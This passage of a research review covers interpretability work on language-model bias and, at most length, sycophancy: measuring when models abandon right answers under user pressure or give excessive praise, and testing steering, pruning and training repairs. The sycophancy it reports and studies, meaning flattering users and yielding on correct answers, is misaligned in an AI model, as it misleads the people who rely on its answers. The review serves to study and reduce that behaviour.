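Karvonen and Marks wanted to close the gap between a model's decisions about applicants who differ only in race. That gap disappears if the model has the same information about every applicant's race. Sun and colleagues wanted a particular answer rate on prompts that always contain both "black" and "white". Removing information about race doesn't make those words equivalent, because they still differ as colours.

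| | Karvonen and Marks | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Accept or reject an applicant | Assign "black" and "white" to two words |
| Signal of race | Names or colleges | Words that can also mean colours |
| Models edited | Gemma and Mistral, 12 to 27 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion weights |
| Unbiased result | Equal interview rates | "Black" gets the negative word half the time |
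| Lean before the edit | In favour of Black applicants | Against "black" |

The hiring study met the conditions for a successful removal, because the gap depended on a variable for race and the models reached the desired result once that variable was the same for everyone. In the association test, the model seems to have been reading "black" and "white" partly as colours already, and without race it relies on the colour black's associations with guilt and weapons. Erasing the difference between the two words altogether should bring the rate to about 50%, since Sun and colleagues varied the word order, but the model might then confuse black paint with white paint.

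The association test may not measure racial bias. If a model is processing "black" as a colour when it pairs the word with "grenade", the pairing doesn't reflect how it represents Black people, and inserting the racial meaning changes what the question is about. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, since a reader sees only the pairing. It is less helpful for predicting how a model will treat a job applicant called DeShawn, because the model's answers changed when it was given names.

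Sun and colleagues hypothesise that the improvement occurs because recognising that a prompt is about race activates safeguards the model learned in post-training, which suppress the stereotype. When the model reads "black" as a colour, they suggest, the safeguards stay inactive. The results for names fit this account. So does *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which signals groups through associated characteristics instead of naming them. On questions whose text contains the answer, it found that responses leaned slightly towards stereotypes with these cues and slightly against stereotypes with explicit labels.

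The hypothesis might also explain the hiring gaps. If recognising race makes a post-trained model treat Black people more favourably, this would offset a negative association in the word test but create unequal outcomes for identical résumés. Adding information about race would therefore reduce bias in the word test, while removing it would reduce bias in hiring.

But clear information about race doesn't always have this effect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on texts that differed in the names they contained, and 18 rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. In Nguyen and Tan's experiments, Gemma 2B favoured white applicants. Telling it not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its bias score for hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, even though the instruction mentions race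 directly. If safeguards exist, they depend on the task and the model.

A simpler explanation of the word test, involving no safeguard, is that "black" has fewer negative associations in the model as a race than as a colour. Researchers could test the two explanations by inserting the same racial meaning into versions of Llama 3 from before and after post-training. If learned safeguards are responsible, the earlier version should improve much less. If the meaning of the word is enough, both versions should improve. The comparison would have to allow for their different initial levels of bias. Researchers could also insert activations from a phrase about chess, where black and white are players. If that lowers the rate as much as the phrase about race does, awareness of race isn't the cause.

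Researchers could also apply affine editing to the association test with names. Moving every name to the midpoint between the groups should bring the rate from 38.5% towards 50%. If the rate rose well above 50%, some negative association must be affecting the answer by another route, and the model's awareness of race had been suppressing it. The same edit should have little effect on prompts with "black" and "white" if the model reads those words as colours. Running the hiring test on the same model would show whether both original results can occur in one model.

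### Removing a political direction

Political slant can also be a property of a single answer, as well as of a difference between two inputs. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a direction for party politics in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 18, a linear reader ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. The difference between the two parties' averages did so only 71.5% of the time, so a direction based on averages, which is where Karvonen and Marks started, would have missed much of the signal.

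Tam projected out the reader's direction while the model completed 150 political prompts, and describes the results as "instructive but uneven". A sentence about Senator Bernie Sanders became a plain biographical description. A sentence about a $15 minimum wage mentioned both higher incomes and possible job losses. But the model still wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, would be "a step back for patient care", and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam does not say how many of the 150 completions were neutral.

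Tam suggests that the remaining slant may be spread throughout the model's weights or occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild it after the edit at layer 18. All three explanations apply only to slant that existed before the edit. The published examples show only edited completions, so the edit may have introduced some of it.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Without any edit, the model answered the same prompt about Medicare for All with a neutral description of the proposal, though the comparison isn't conclusive because the two studies may have presented the prompt differently. The study also recorded where 84 prompts lay along the political direction. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, so zero is almost exactly the midpoint between the parties, and affine editing based on the tweets would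 have done nearly the same as zeroing. But the prompts averaged 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, even though the model's answers to them were balanced. Their standard deviation was 0.07, so zero was about 2.4 standard deviations below their average. The midpoint between the two groups of politicians was therefore an unusual state for the model, and moving it there could have disturbed answers that were already neutral.

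## Can sycophancy be removed without making a model ignore good evidence?

The edits in the hiring study had a clear goal, because an applicant's race should not affect a hiring decision. Sycophancy is harder to target because a user's message often should change a model's answer. For example, if a user reports that a medicine's label gives a lower dose than the model did, it is dangerous for the model to stick to its answer.

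### When is a change of answer sycophantic?

A model that switches to the user's view after the user objects to its answer isn't necessarily being sycophantic. It may have been so close to undecided that it would have given the other answer on a second try anyway, or its first answer may have been wrong. To find out whether the objection caused the change, a researcher has to compare what the model says with and without the objection over many questions. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, calculate the sycophancy rate from the questions that a model first answered correctly.

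A model can score a perfect zero on this measure by never changing its mind. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore sets two requirements. Let Q be the question, C the evidence in the prompt, and P the pressure from the user:

pressure independence: P(answer | P, C, Q) = P(answer | C, Q)
evidence responsiveness: P(answer | P, C, Q) ≠ P(answer | P, C′, Q)

where C′ is different evidence. A stubborn model meets the first requirement and fails the second. The second is rather weak, since it asks only that different evidence should lead to different answers, and not that the answers should move the right way. The first may be too strict, because even a bare opinion can carry some information.

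Bayes' rule shows how much a model's confidence should change when someone disagrees with it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is 90% confident in one of them, which is odds of 9 to 1. A user who is right about such questions 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, picks the other answer. The odds fall to 9 × 0.4/0.6, or 6 to 1, so the model should keep its answer with 86% confidence. If the disagreement comes instead from a reference work that is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47 to 1, and the model should switch. If the model was initially only 55% confident, the user's opinion alone should change its answer. A model should therefore sometimes change its answer, depending on how confident it is and how reliable the source is.

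In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge an update by the evidence available when the model answers, whether or not the new answer is right. By this standard, a model's update is warranted when it follows a good textbook, even on the rare page with a mistake. They treat Bayes' rule as an ideal and don't assume that models follow it.

Measured rates of sycophancy also depend on how the user objects. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that the form of the pressure mattered more than its strength. Appeals to authority were more effective than social pressure in a single message, but less effective when the user kept pushing. A repair that reduces sycophancy for one kind of objection may reduce it less for another.

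### Steering that lowers the rate

Genadi and colleagues tested two small models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained a linear classifier on the output of each attention head to tell when the model gave way and when it held firm. Then they steered the most informative heads in the direction of holding firm. For comparison, they applied the same method to other parts of the model, steered in random directions, and instructed the model to stay truthful.

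| Sycophancy rate | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, learned direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Whole layer vector, learned direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The effect in Llama is substantial, though a random push produced about a third of it. The effect in Gemma may be due to chance. If the test set had 164 questions, which would fit the percentages, the rate fell only from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90. Steering worked less well on other question sets. On MMLU, for example, it lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, slightly less than the instruction did.

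As in the earlier steering experiments, knowing where the information is stored was a poor guide to where an edit would work. A classifier trained on Gemma's whole layer vector could identify sycophantic cases with 99.6% accuracy, but steering that vector did not help.

The steered models still corrected some of their wrong answers after an objection. The accuracy figures imply that, with steering, the share corrected rose from about 24% to 39% in Gemma and fell only from 25% to 22% in Llama. But the objection contained no evidence, so the experiment can't show how the steered models would react to a textbook or a search result.

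In a later study, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) report much larger reductions. They gave five 8-billion-weight models multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong answer from one or two invented experts, such as a Stanford professor. They used integrated gradients, the attribution method described earlier, to find the five tokens that contributed most to each answer. They then blanked out these tokens, recorded how the activations changed, and averaged the changes to build a steering vector.

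Steering lowered the rate at which models chose the experts' wrong answer in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout. The rate fell from 57.0% to 25.3% in one layout for Qwen3-8B, and from 96.1% to 25.1% in one for Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct. Four of the five models ended up between 24.3% and 25.3% in their best layouts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that steering brings the models into a similar internal state in which they defer much less. In the other layouts, the final rates varied more, with a high of 63.4%.

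There is a less flattering explanation for a floor near 25%. Each question had four options, and the researchers ran it three times, once with each wrong option as the experts' claim. If a model ignores the claims completely and gets a share a of the questions right, each of its mistakes matches exactly one of the three claims, so

match rate = (1 − a)/3

A model with 70% accuracy would match the experts 10% of the time. A match rate of 25% corresponds to 25% accuracy, the same as guessing. A model that gave the same letter every time would also score about 25%. The steered models may have kept their knowledge and still followed the experts occasionally, or they may have stopped answering the questions properly. The study doesn't report their accuracy after steering. It used the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate, and selecting them this way would favour settings that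 break the model. The published formula also adds the five tokens' influence to the activations, although the obvious way to weaken that influence would be to subtract it.

Even if the models kept their knowledge, it isn't clear that they improved. The opinion of a named professor in the relevant field is better evidence than a user's hunch, but every expert in the test was wrong, so a model that had lost all ability to learn from experts would have done very well.

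### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the share of right answers that models gave up under pressure (the yielding rate) and the share of wrong answers that they corrected after reading a note (the updating rate). They asked four models questions from four datasets. If the model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. If it was wrong, the model received either a reference note supporting the right answer or the same note phrased as the user's opinion.

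Before any repair, the four models yielded in 17 to 74% of cases on average and updated in 54 to 64%. All four updated less when the note came from the user, which is some evidence that they were not just trying to please the user.

The researchers then trained each model to keep its correct answers under pressure, using preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. The table shows the percentage-point changes in Llama-3.1-8B.

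| Dataset | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On EX-FEVER, the training did more harm than good. On a separate part of that dataset, the untrained model had given in to a bare objection in 91% of cases and accepted a correct reference note in 80%. If those rates also hold for the test questions, the trained model still gave in more than half the time but accepted a correct note only about a quarter of the time. This problem may be especially likely with true-or-false questions, because changing an answer always means switching to the opposite one, and a model can learn not to switch without learning anything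 about the reasons for switching.

Both behaviours improved on PopQA, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Across all models and datasets, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12 at least one kind of updating got worse, though some of these losses were tiny. In Qwen3-8B, which had rarely yielded before the training, yielding rose on all four datasets.

To see why the two behaviours are so often linked, Ma, Zou and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 out of 50. Two random sets of 50 neurons would almost never overlap, because the models have hundreds of thousands of neurons.

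They also computed a direction for each behaviour by averaging how the follow-up message changed the activations. They compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. The average cosine was between 0.40 and 0.84 for every model and dataset.

Neither finding is conclusive. The researchers scored neurons by their effect on the margin between the right and wrong answers, so a neuron that helps to produce answers of any kind could make both lists. Both directions also include any effect that a second message has on the activations regardless of its content. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a cosine of 0.785 in a similar comparison, but still got values between 0.6 and 0.9 after shuffling the labels, and withdrew that piece of evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues did not report such a test, though their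 cosines might pass it.

If the yielding and updating directions overlap, researchers can project the updating direction out of the yielding direction before steering. Steering along what is left should then not move the activation along the updating direction. Ma, Zou and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA and counted a setting as selective if yielding did not rise and both kinds of updating improved. The number of selective settings rose modestly, from 5 to 10 out of 36. The test set had only about 120 questions, so a single answer could decide whether a setting counted. Qwen3's only selective setting left yielding unchanged and improved each kind of updating by 1.3 points, or about one question.

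### Pruning a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy and the use of good evidence are fundamentally connected, because both involve revising answers in light of new information. In their account, sycophancy occurs when this generally useful process gives a user's word too much weight. They first tested four commercial models on hard multiple-choice questions, adding a sentence that endorsed a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, the models that switched usually sided with the professor.

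Telling models that only a private grader, not the user, would see their answers made little difference to whether they went along with a false claim. Approval may still have contributed to this behavior during training.

A comparison of two Anthropic models shows why a low sycophancy rate can mislead. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 rejected a lot of correct suggestions. Opus 5 may hold its first answers with more confidence, which would lower both numbers. To rule out this explanation, the researchers compared each model with and without anti-sycophancy instructions. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet the more they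 reduced a model's willingness to follow the user, the more they tended to reduce its willingness to follow credible sources (a correlation of 0.87).

They then looked for the weights responsible, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For a weight w and a reply with loss ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, the predicted effect of deleting the weight is

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

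A positive value means that the reply becomes less likely. The search had four steps:

1. Collect 512 cases in which the model gave up a right answer because the user suggested another or expressed doubt, and average the predicted change for each weight. This is its pruning score.
2. Do the same for 512 ordinary replies, but ignore the sign, so that the score measures any disturbance.
3. Protect the 0.005% of weights in each matrix that would disturb ordinary replies most.
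4. Set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest pruning scores, ranked within each matrix.

The pruning score keeps its positive or negative sign, unlike the neuron score that led to erratic results in the *Fairness Pruning* experiments. A thousand weights is about one in ten million of the eligible weights. Neither set of examples contained a correct suggestion or a claim from a credible source.

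| Share of right answers given up | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar wording | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| New dataset, familiar wording | 58.9% | 39.0% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| User objects after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| User offers an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

The reduction carried over to questions and kinds of pressure not used in the search, although the models still often gave way. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed almost nothing. The pruned models mostly kept their general abilities. Llama's MMLU score went from 57.0% to 57.7%, and the largest fall, in Qwen, was from 67.9% to 64.3%. The models could still learn from examples in a prompt, such as working out from a dozen labelled news stories what the arbitrary labels "foo" and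 "bar" meant.

Instructing Llama to question the user's claims lowered its sycophancy rate further than pruning did, to 21.8% on familiar wording, but also cut its MMLU score to 35.9%. By the usual standards, then, the pruning was precise and successful.

It also weakened warranted updating. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved the model towards the answer it endorsed:

movement = log-odds of the answer with the claim − log-odds without it

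| Claim | Llama, before → after | Change | Qwen, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | −35% | 16.37 → 9.42 | −42% |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | −40% | 24.97 → 15.91 | −36% |
| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | −50% | 19.06 → 13.29 | −30% |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | −53% | 24.86 → 18.72 | −25% |

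In Llama, pruning weakened good corrections more than it reduced sycophancy. Before pruning, a reliable source that gave the right answer typically multiplied the odds of that answer by about 460. Afterwards, it multiplied them by about 17. In Qwen, by contrast, the user's wrong claims lost the most influence.

A good repair would make the model distinguish more sharply between a user's hunch and a reliable source. For wrong answers, a reliable source moved Llama 1.16 times as far as the user did before pruning and 1.07 times as far afterward, so Llama became slightly worse at telling them apart. Qwen became slightly better with the same method, as its ratio rose from 1.53 to 1.69.

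The researchers also repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. Of the 1,000 weights this selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. For a search based on recalling facts, the overlap was only about 1%, so the shared weights aren't just those that matter for answering questions. This control makes the study better evidence for a shared mechanism than the lists of neurons. Still, repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples gave a much higher overlap, 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so much of each set seems to be specific to one behaviour. The mechanism may also be specific to factual questions, since the pruning did not consistently reduce other kinds of flattery. For example, positive feedback on users' arguments became slightly less common in Llama but more common in Qwen.

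### Giving the model room to reason

In the experiments on commercial models, the prompt told the model to reply with a single letter, and Lee gives reason to suspect that this limit matters. Lee asked four small models multiple-choice questions, objected to every answer without giving a reason, and varied how much each model could write before its final answer.

| Model and dataset | Longest reply (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
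|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

Longer replies barely changed how often the models caved, except in one case where it rose by five points, but they greatly increased self-correction. Whether an objection helps overall follows from simple arithmetic. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, c the correction rate and k the rate of caving, then

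change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

so objections help whenever a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, this threshold is 76% and the accuracy was 66%. A better model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair, so the same willingness to reconsider can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

When Qwen3-4B had to answer at once, steering failed to separate caving (abandoning a right answer) from correcting a wrong one. Steering at one layer reduced caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. With short replies, a predictor trained to identify which wrong answers a model would correct could also identify, to some extent, which right answers it would abandon. With long replies, the predictor added no information beyond the model's confidence. Lee concludes that a single tendency to switch answers governs both behaviours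 when the model can't finish its reasoning, and that the behaviours are separate when it can.

This weakens but doesn't refute the case for an unavoidable trade-off. Lee's objections contained no evidence, so the corrections came from the model reconsidering its answers, not from anything the user supplied. Lee also ran almost all the steering experiments without reasoning, because long replies took too much compute. Nobody has yet shown that steering becomes selective when models can think first. Repeating the pruning study with full replies would also be useful, since a model that can reason about a source might depend less on the deleted weights.

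### Could better selection separate the two?

These methods may have failed because they weren't designed to protect warranted updating. Shapira and colleagues left it out of the examples to preserve because they wanted to see if it would suffer. A developer could include it, and the two searches selected mostly different weights. Ma, Zou and colleagues found encouraging evidence from training. When they taught Llama-3.1 both to resist pressure and to accept evidence, yielding on EX-FEVER fell by 26.4 points and updating rose slightly, instead of falling by about 50 points. But the joint training had mixed results in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

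An older experiment also suggests that fine-tuning models to disagree with mistaken users made them much less willing to accept good corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the right answer while admitting to being unsure. The fine-tuned models accepted only 27 to 47% of these corrections. Models trained to reason in steps, with a reward for steps that reduced uncertainty about the right answer, accepted 65 to 80% and were also much better at resisting false claims. The original models, when told to think step by step, accepted 61 to 75% of the corrections but rarely resisted false claims.

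A user's hesitant suggestion is weak evidence whether it is right or wrong. A model can accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones only by checking them against information it already has, and deleting weights doesn't give it that ability. If the model already has the ability, deleting weights might reveal it by reducing the influence of the user's opinion. But the deletion must not also make the model rely less on a textbook when it has no information of its own to check the textbook against.

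A method can also select parts of the input instead of parts of the model. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's own judgement to find the words that express pressure and the words that supply information, then reduces attention to the pressure and increases attention to the information. This fits the problem better than deleting a component, because the same part of the network can still handle both kinds of message. However, the method depends on the model's judgement, and pressure and information are often hard to separate, as in "I'm a nurse and I think it's 50 milligrams."

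Lee steered a model towards keeping its answer only when the answer was probably right, and measured how much errors in that judgement reduced the benefit. Steering with perfect knowledge of which answers were right raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points. Steering with the best available predictor, which ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, raised it by at most 0.4 points.

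## Why can a behaviour survive the removal of the parts that carry it?

After Shapira and colleagues deleted the weights that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, Llama still often gave in to users. Their search may have missed some of the relevant weights. But a behaviour can also survive because other parts of the model can produce it after the parts that normally do so are removed.

### Testing what is enough and what is needed

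A part is sufficient for a behaviour if activating it produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. In the toy model that flatters the user whenever either of two parts fires, each part is sufficient and neither is necessary. Steering a model towards a behaviour tests sufficiency, while deletion tests necessity. So even if adding a direction makes a model more sycophantic, removing that direction may not make it less sycophantic.

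Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ran both tests on Gemma-2-9B in *Gotta Catch them all*. They put the model in situations with social pressure, such as a manager asking it to approve misleading results, and told it to play either an agreeable person or a balanced, honest one. For each situation, they subtracted the activations for the honest persona from those for the agreeable one. They then kept the few directions that accounted for most of these differences.

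The sufficiency test has three steps:

1. Run the model with the honest persona.
2. At one layer, add the average difference along the chosen directions.
3. Divide the resulting change in behaviour by the change that the agreeable persona itself causes.

The necessity test has four:

1. Run the model with the agreeable persona.
2. At one layer, project the chosen directions out of the last token's activations.
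3. Measure how much the probabilities for the next token change.
4. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions, and again after setting the whole layer to zero.

The score is then

necessity = (change from chosen directions − change from random directions) / (change from zeroing the layer − change from random directions)

It is 0 if the chosen directions matter no more than random ones, and 1 if removing them is as disruptive as zeroing the layer.

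### Three proposed modes of sycophancy

Jain and colleagues propose that models can be sycophantic in three ways: by being warm and accommodating, by flattering people to win approval, and by giving in to avoid conflict. They wrote a persona for each and tested them in 948 situations.

| Mode | Share of the shift recovered by adding 8 directions | Necessity of 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.86 | 6.3% |
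| Flattery | 0.98 | 0.8% |
| Conflict avoidance | 0.40 | 1.2% |

A different way of choosing the directions raised the necessity score for flattery to 6.8%, but no score reached 7%. Jain and colleagues conclude that a few directions can induce a mode but the model has other ways to sustain it. Only the sufficiency result for flattery is stable. For conflict avoidance, the share recovered was 1.53 with four directions but 0.12 with 16.

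The low necessity scores are weaker evidence than they look, because zeroing a whole layer damages far more than sycophancy. The test also looked only at the first token of the reply, which may hardly depend on the persona. In one published example, the honest and conflict-avoiding replies to a doctor's compliment both begin with "That's". Near the model's last layer, the predictions for the agreeable and honest personas differed by only 0.05 to 0.11 on the study's measure, while other figures in the study imply that zeroing a layer caused a change of about 1.6 to 3.6. An edit that completely turned an agreeable run into an honest one would therefore score only about 1 to 7%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different experiments, but it suggests that the test could hardly have given a high score. Comparing the edited run with the honest run would have been more informative.

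The model could also recover the mode after the edit. The persona's instructions were still in the prompt, so attention heads in later layers could read them again.

Jain and colleagues looked for backups by removing attention heads in groups. Among three heads, two in layer 22 and one in layer 18, removing certain pairs did only 16 to 28% as much damage as the separate removals added together. They concluded that the three heads substitute for one another, but removing a pair of backups should do more damage than the sum, as in the toy model. Because the damage was less than half the sum, it was also less than the damage from removing the more important head of the pair alone, so removing the other head as well undid some of the damage. That fits heads that work against each other, like the connections in the Space Invaders network.

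A group of ten heads is a better candidate for having backups within it. Removing all ten together did 148% as much damage for flattery, and 127% as much for conflict avoidance, as the total from removing them separately, as you would expect if the heads back each other up.

It is also unclear whether the three modes occur in ordinary use, since both tests relied on personas. Jain and colleagues also wrote 80 scenarios without personas, and a classifier told the three modes apart in 96.7% of cases at layer 18. However, each mode had its own kind of scenario, such as an angry opponent for conflict avoidance, so the classifier may have recognised the scenario rather than the mode. After a correction for the general effect of having a persona, a classifier trained on the persona prompts identified the mode in 58% of the new scenarios at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing.

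### Separate directions and shared heads

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours that are simpler than personas: sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it repeats a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement if it repeats a user's claim that the answer is 6. Sycophantic praise is a remark such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer. To avoid confusing sycophancy with ignorance, the researchers used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion.

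The direction for each behaviour came from the difference in average activations between the ends of replies that showed the behaviour and the ends of replies that didn't. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both in every layer.

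They then steered along each direction and measured all three behaviours. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
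| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that the behaviours are separable, but it mostly shows that steering can produce sycophantic agreement. The unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims on these questions, so the researchers could only steer sycophantic agreement upwards. They tried to reduce it on a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B agreed with users' false claims 49.8% of the time. Steering barely changed genuine agreement, but it only lowered sycophantic agreement to 45.3%, which is too small a drop to be much of a repair.

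Genuine agreement is also easier to preserve than warranted updating, in which a model changes its answer for good reason. Warranted updating overlapped with sycophancy in the pruning study, but this test didn't involve it, because the model already had the right answer.

The results for praise are a strong reason not to rely on a single sycophancy score, because a developer could reduce agreement with false claims and leave flattery unchanged. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery separately by comparing the praise in a reply with what the user's contribution and expected ability warranted. It found excessive praise in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate depended heavily on the subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 41.9% on moral questions and 0.3% on chemistry, so a sycophancy test built from science questions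 would have missed nearly all of the excessive praise.

Other evidence suggests that some of the parts that respond to a user's wrong opinion also respond to false statements when no user is involved. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked the attention heads in twelve models in two ways: by how much their output differed between users with wrong and right opinions, and by how much it differed between false and true statements with no user. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

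Two behaviours can share heads but have separate directions, because one head can add different vectors for different inputs. Pandey found that agreement about opinions used many of the same heads as agreement about facts, but that their directions were almost at right angles to each other. Deleting a shared head would affect both behaviours, while editing one direction might affect only one.

Zeroing the shared heads also raised Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70%. The heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which the model needs in order to resist agreeing. In the models with 70 billion weights, restoring the heads' normal activations in a disrupted run was enough to bring back the original output, but removing the heads no longer had a clear effect.

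Training can change the behaviour while leaving these heads in place. The sycophancy rate was 39% in Llama-3.1-70B and 3.5% in its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretraining but newer post-training. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey describes this as training that masks the circuit without removing it. But if the heads detect false claims, a good repair should keep them, so their survival doesn't show that the training was superficial.

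### How later layers make up for a loss

A part that contributes a lot to an answer can seem unimportant in a deletion test because later parts can compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the attention layers of a 7-billion-weight model one at a time while it completed factual sentences. When they removed an important layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that word's score.

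If a layer adds 10 points to a word's score, deleting it might lower the score by only 3, because later layers make up the other 7. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a component is unimportant because deleting it has little effect. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, and researchers now usually call it self-repair. The later layers compensate without learning anything, since their weights stay the same and only their inputs change.

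*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that when a single attention head is removed, the model often partly compensates, which the paper calls self-repair. This was true of many heads, including some in the last layer, where no later layer can compensate. It happens partly because the model rescales its activations before computing the final probabilities. Removing one contribution can make the total smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. This could in principle also have hidden the effect of deleting the religion neuron in Llama's last layer, though a single neuron would probably change the total very little.

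*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. Removing all three lowered the model's margin in favour of the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

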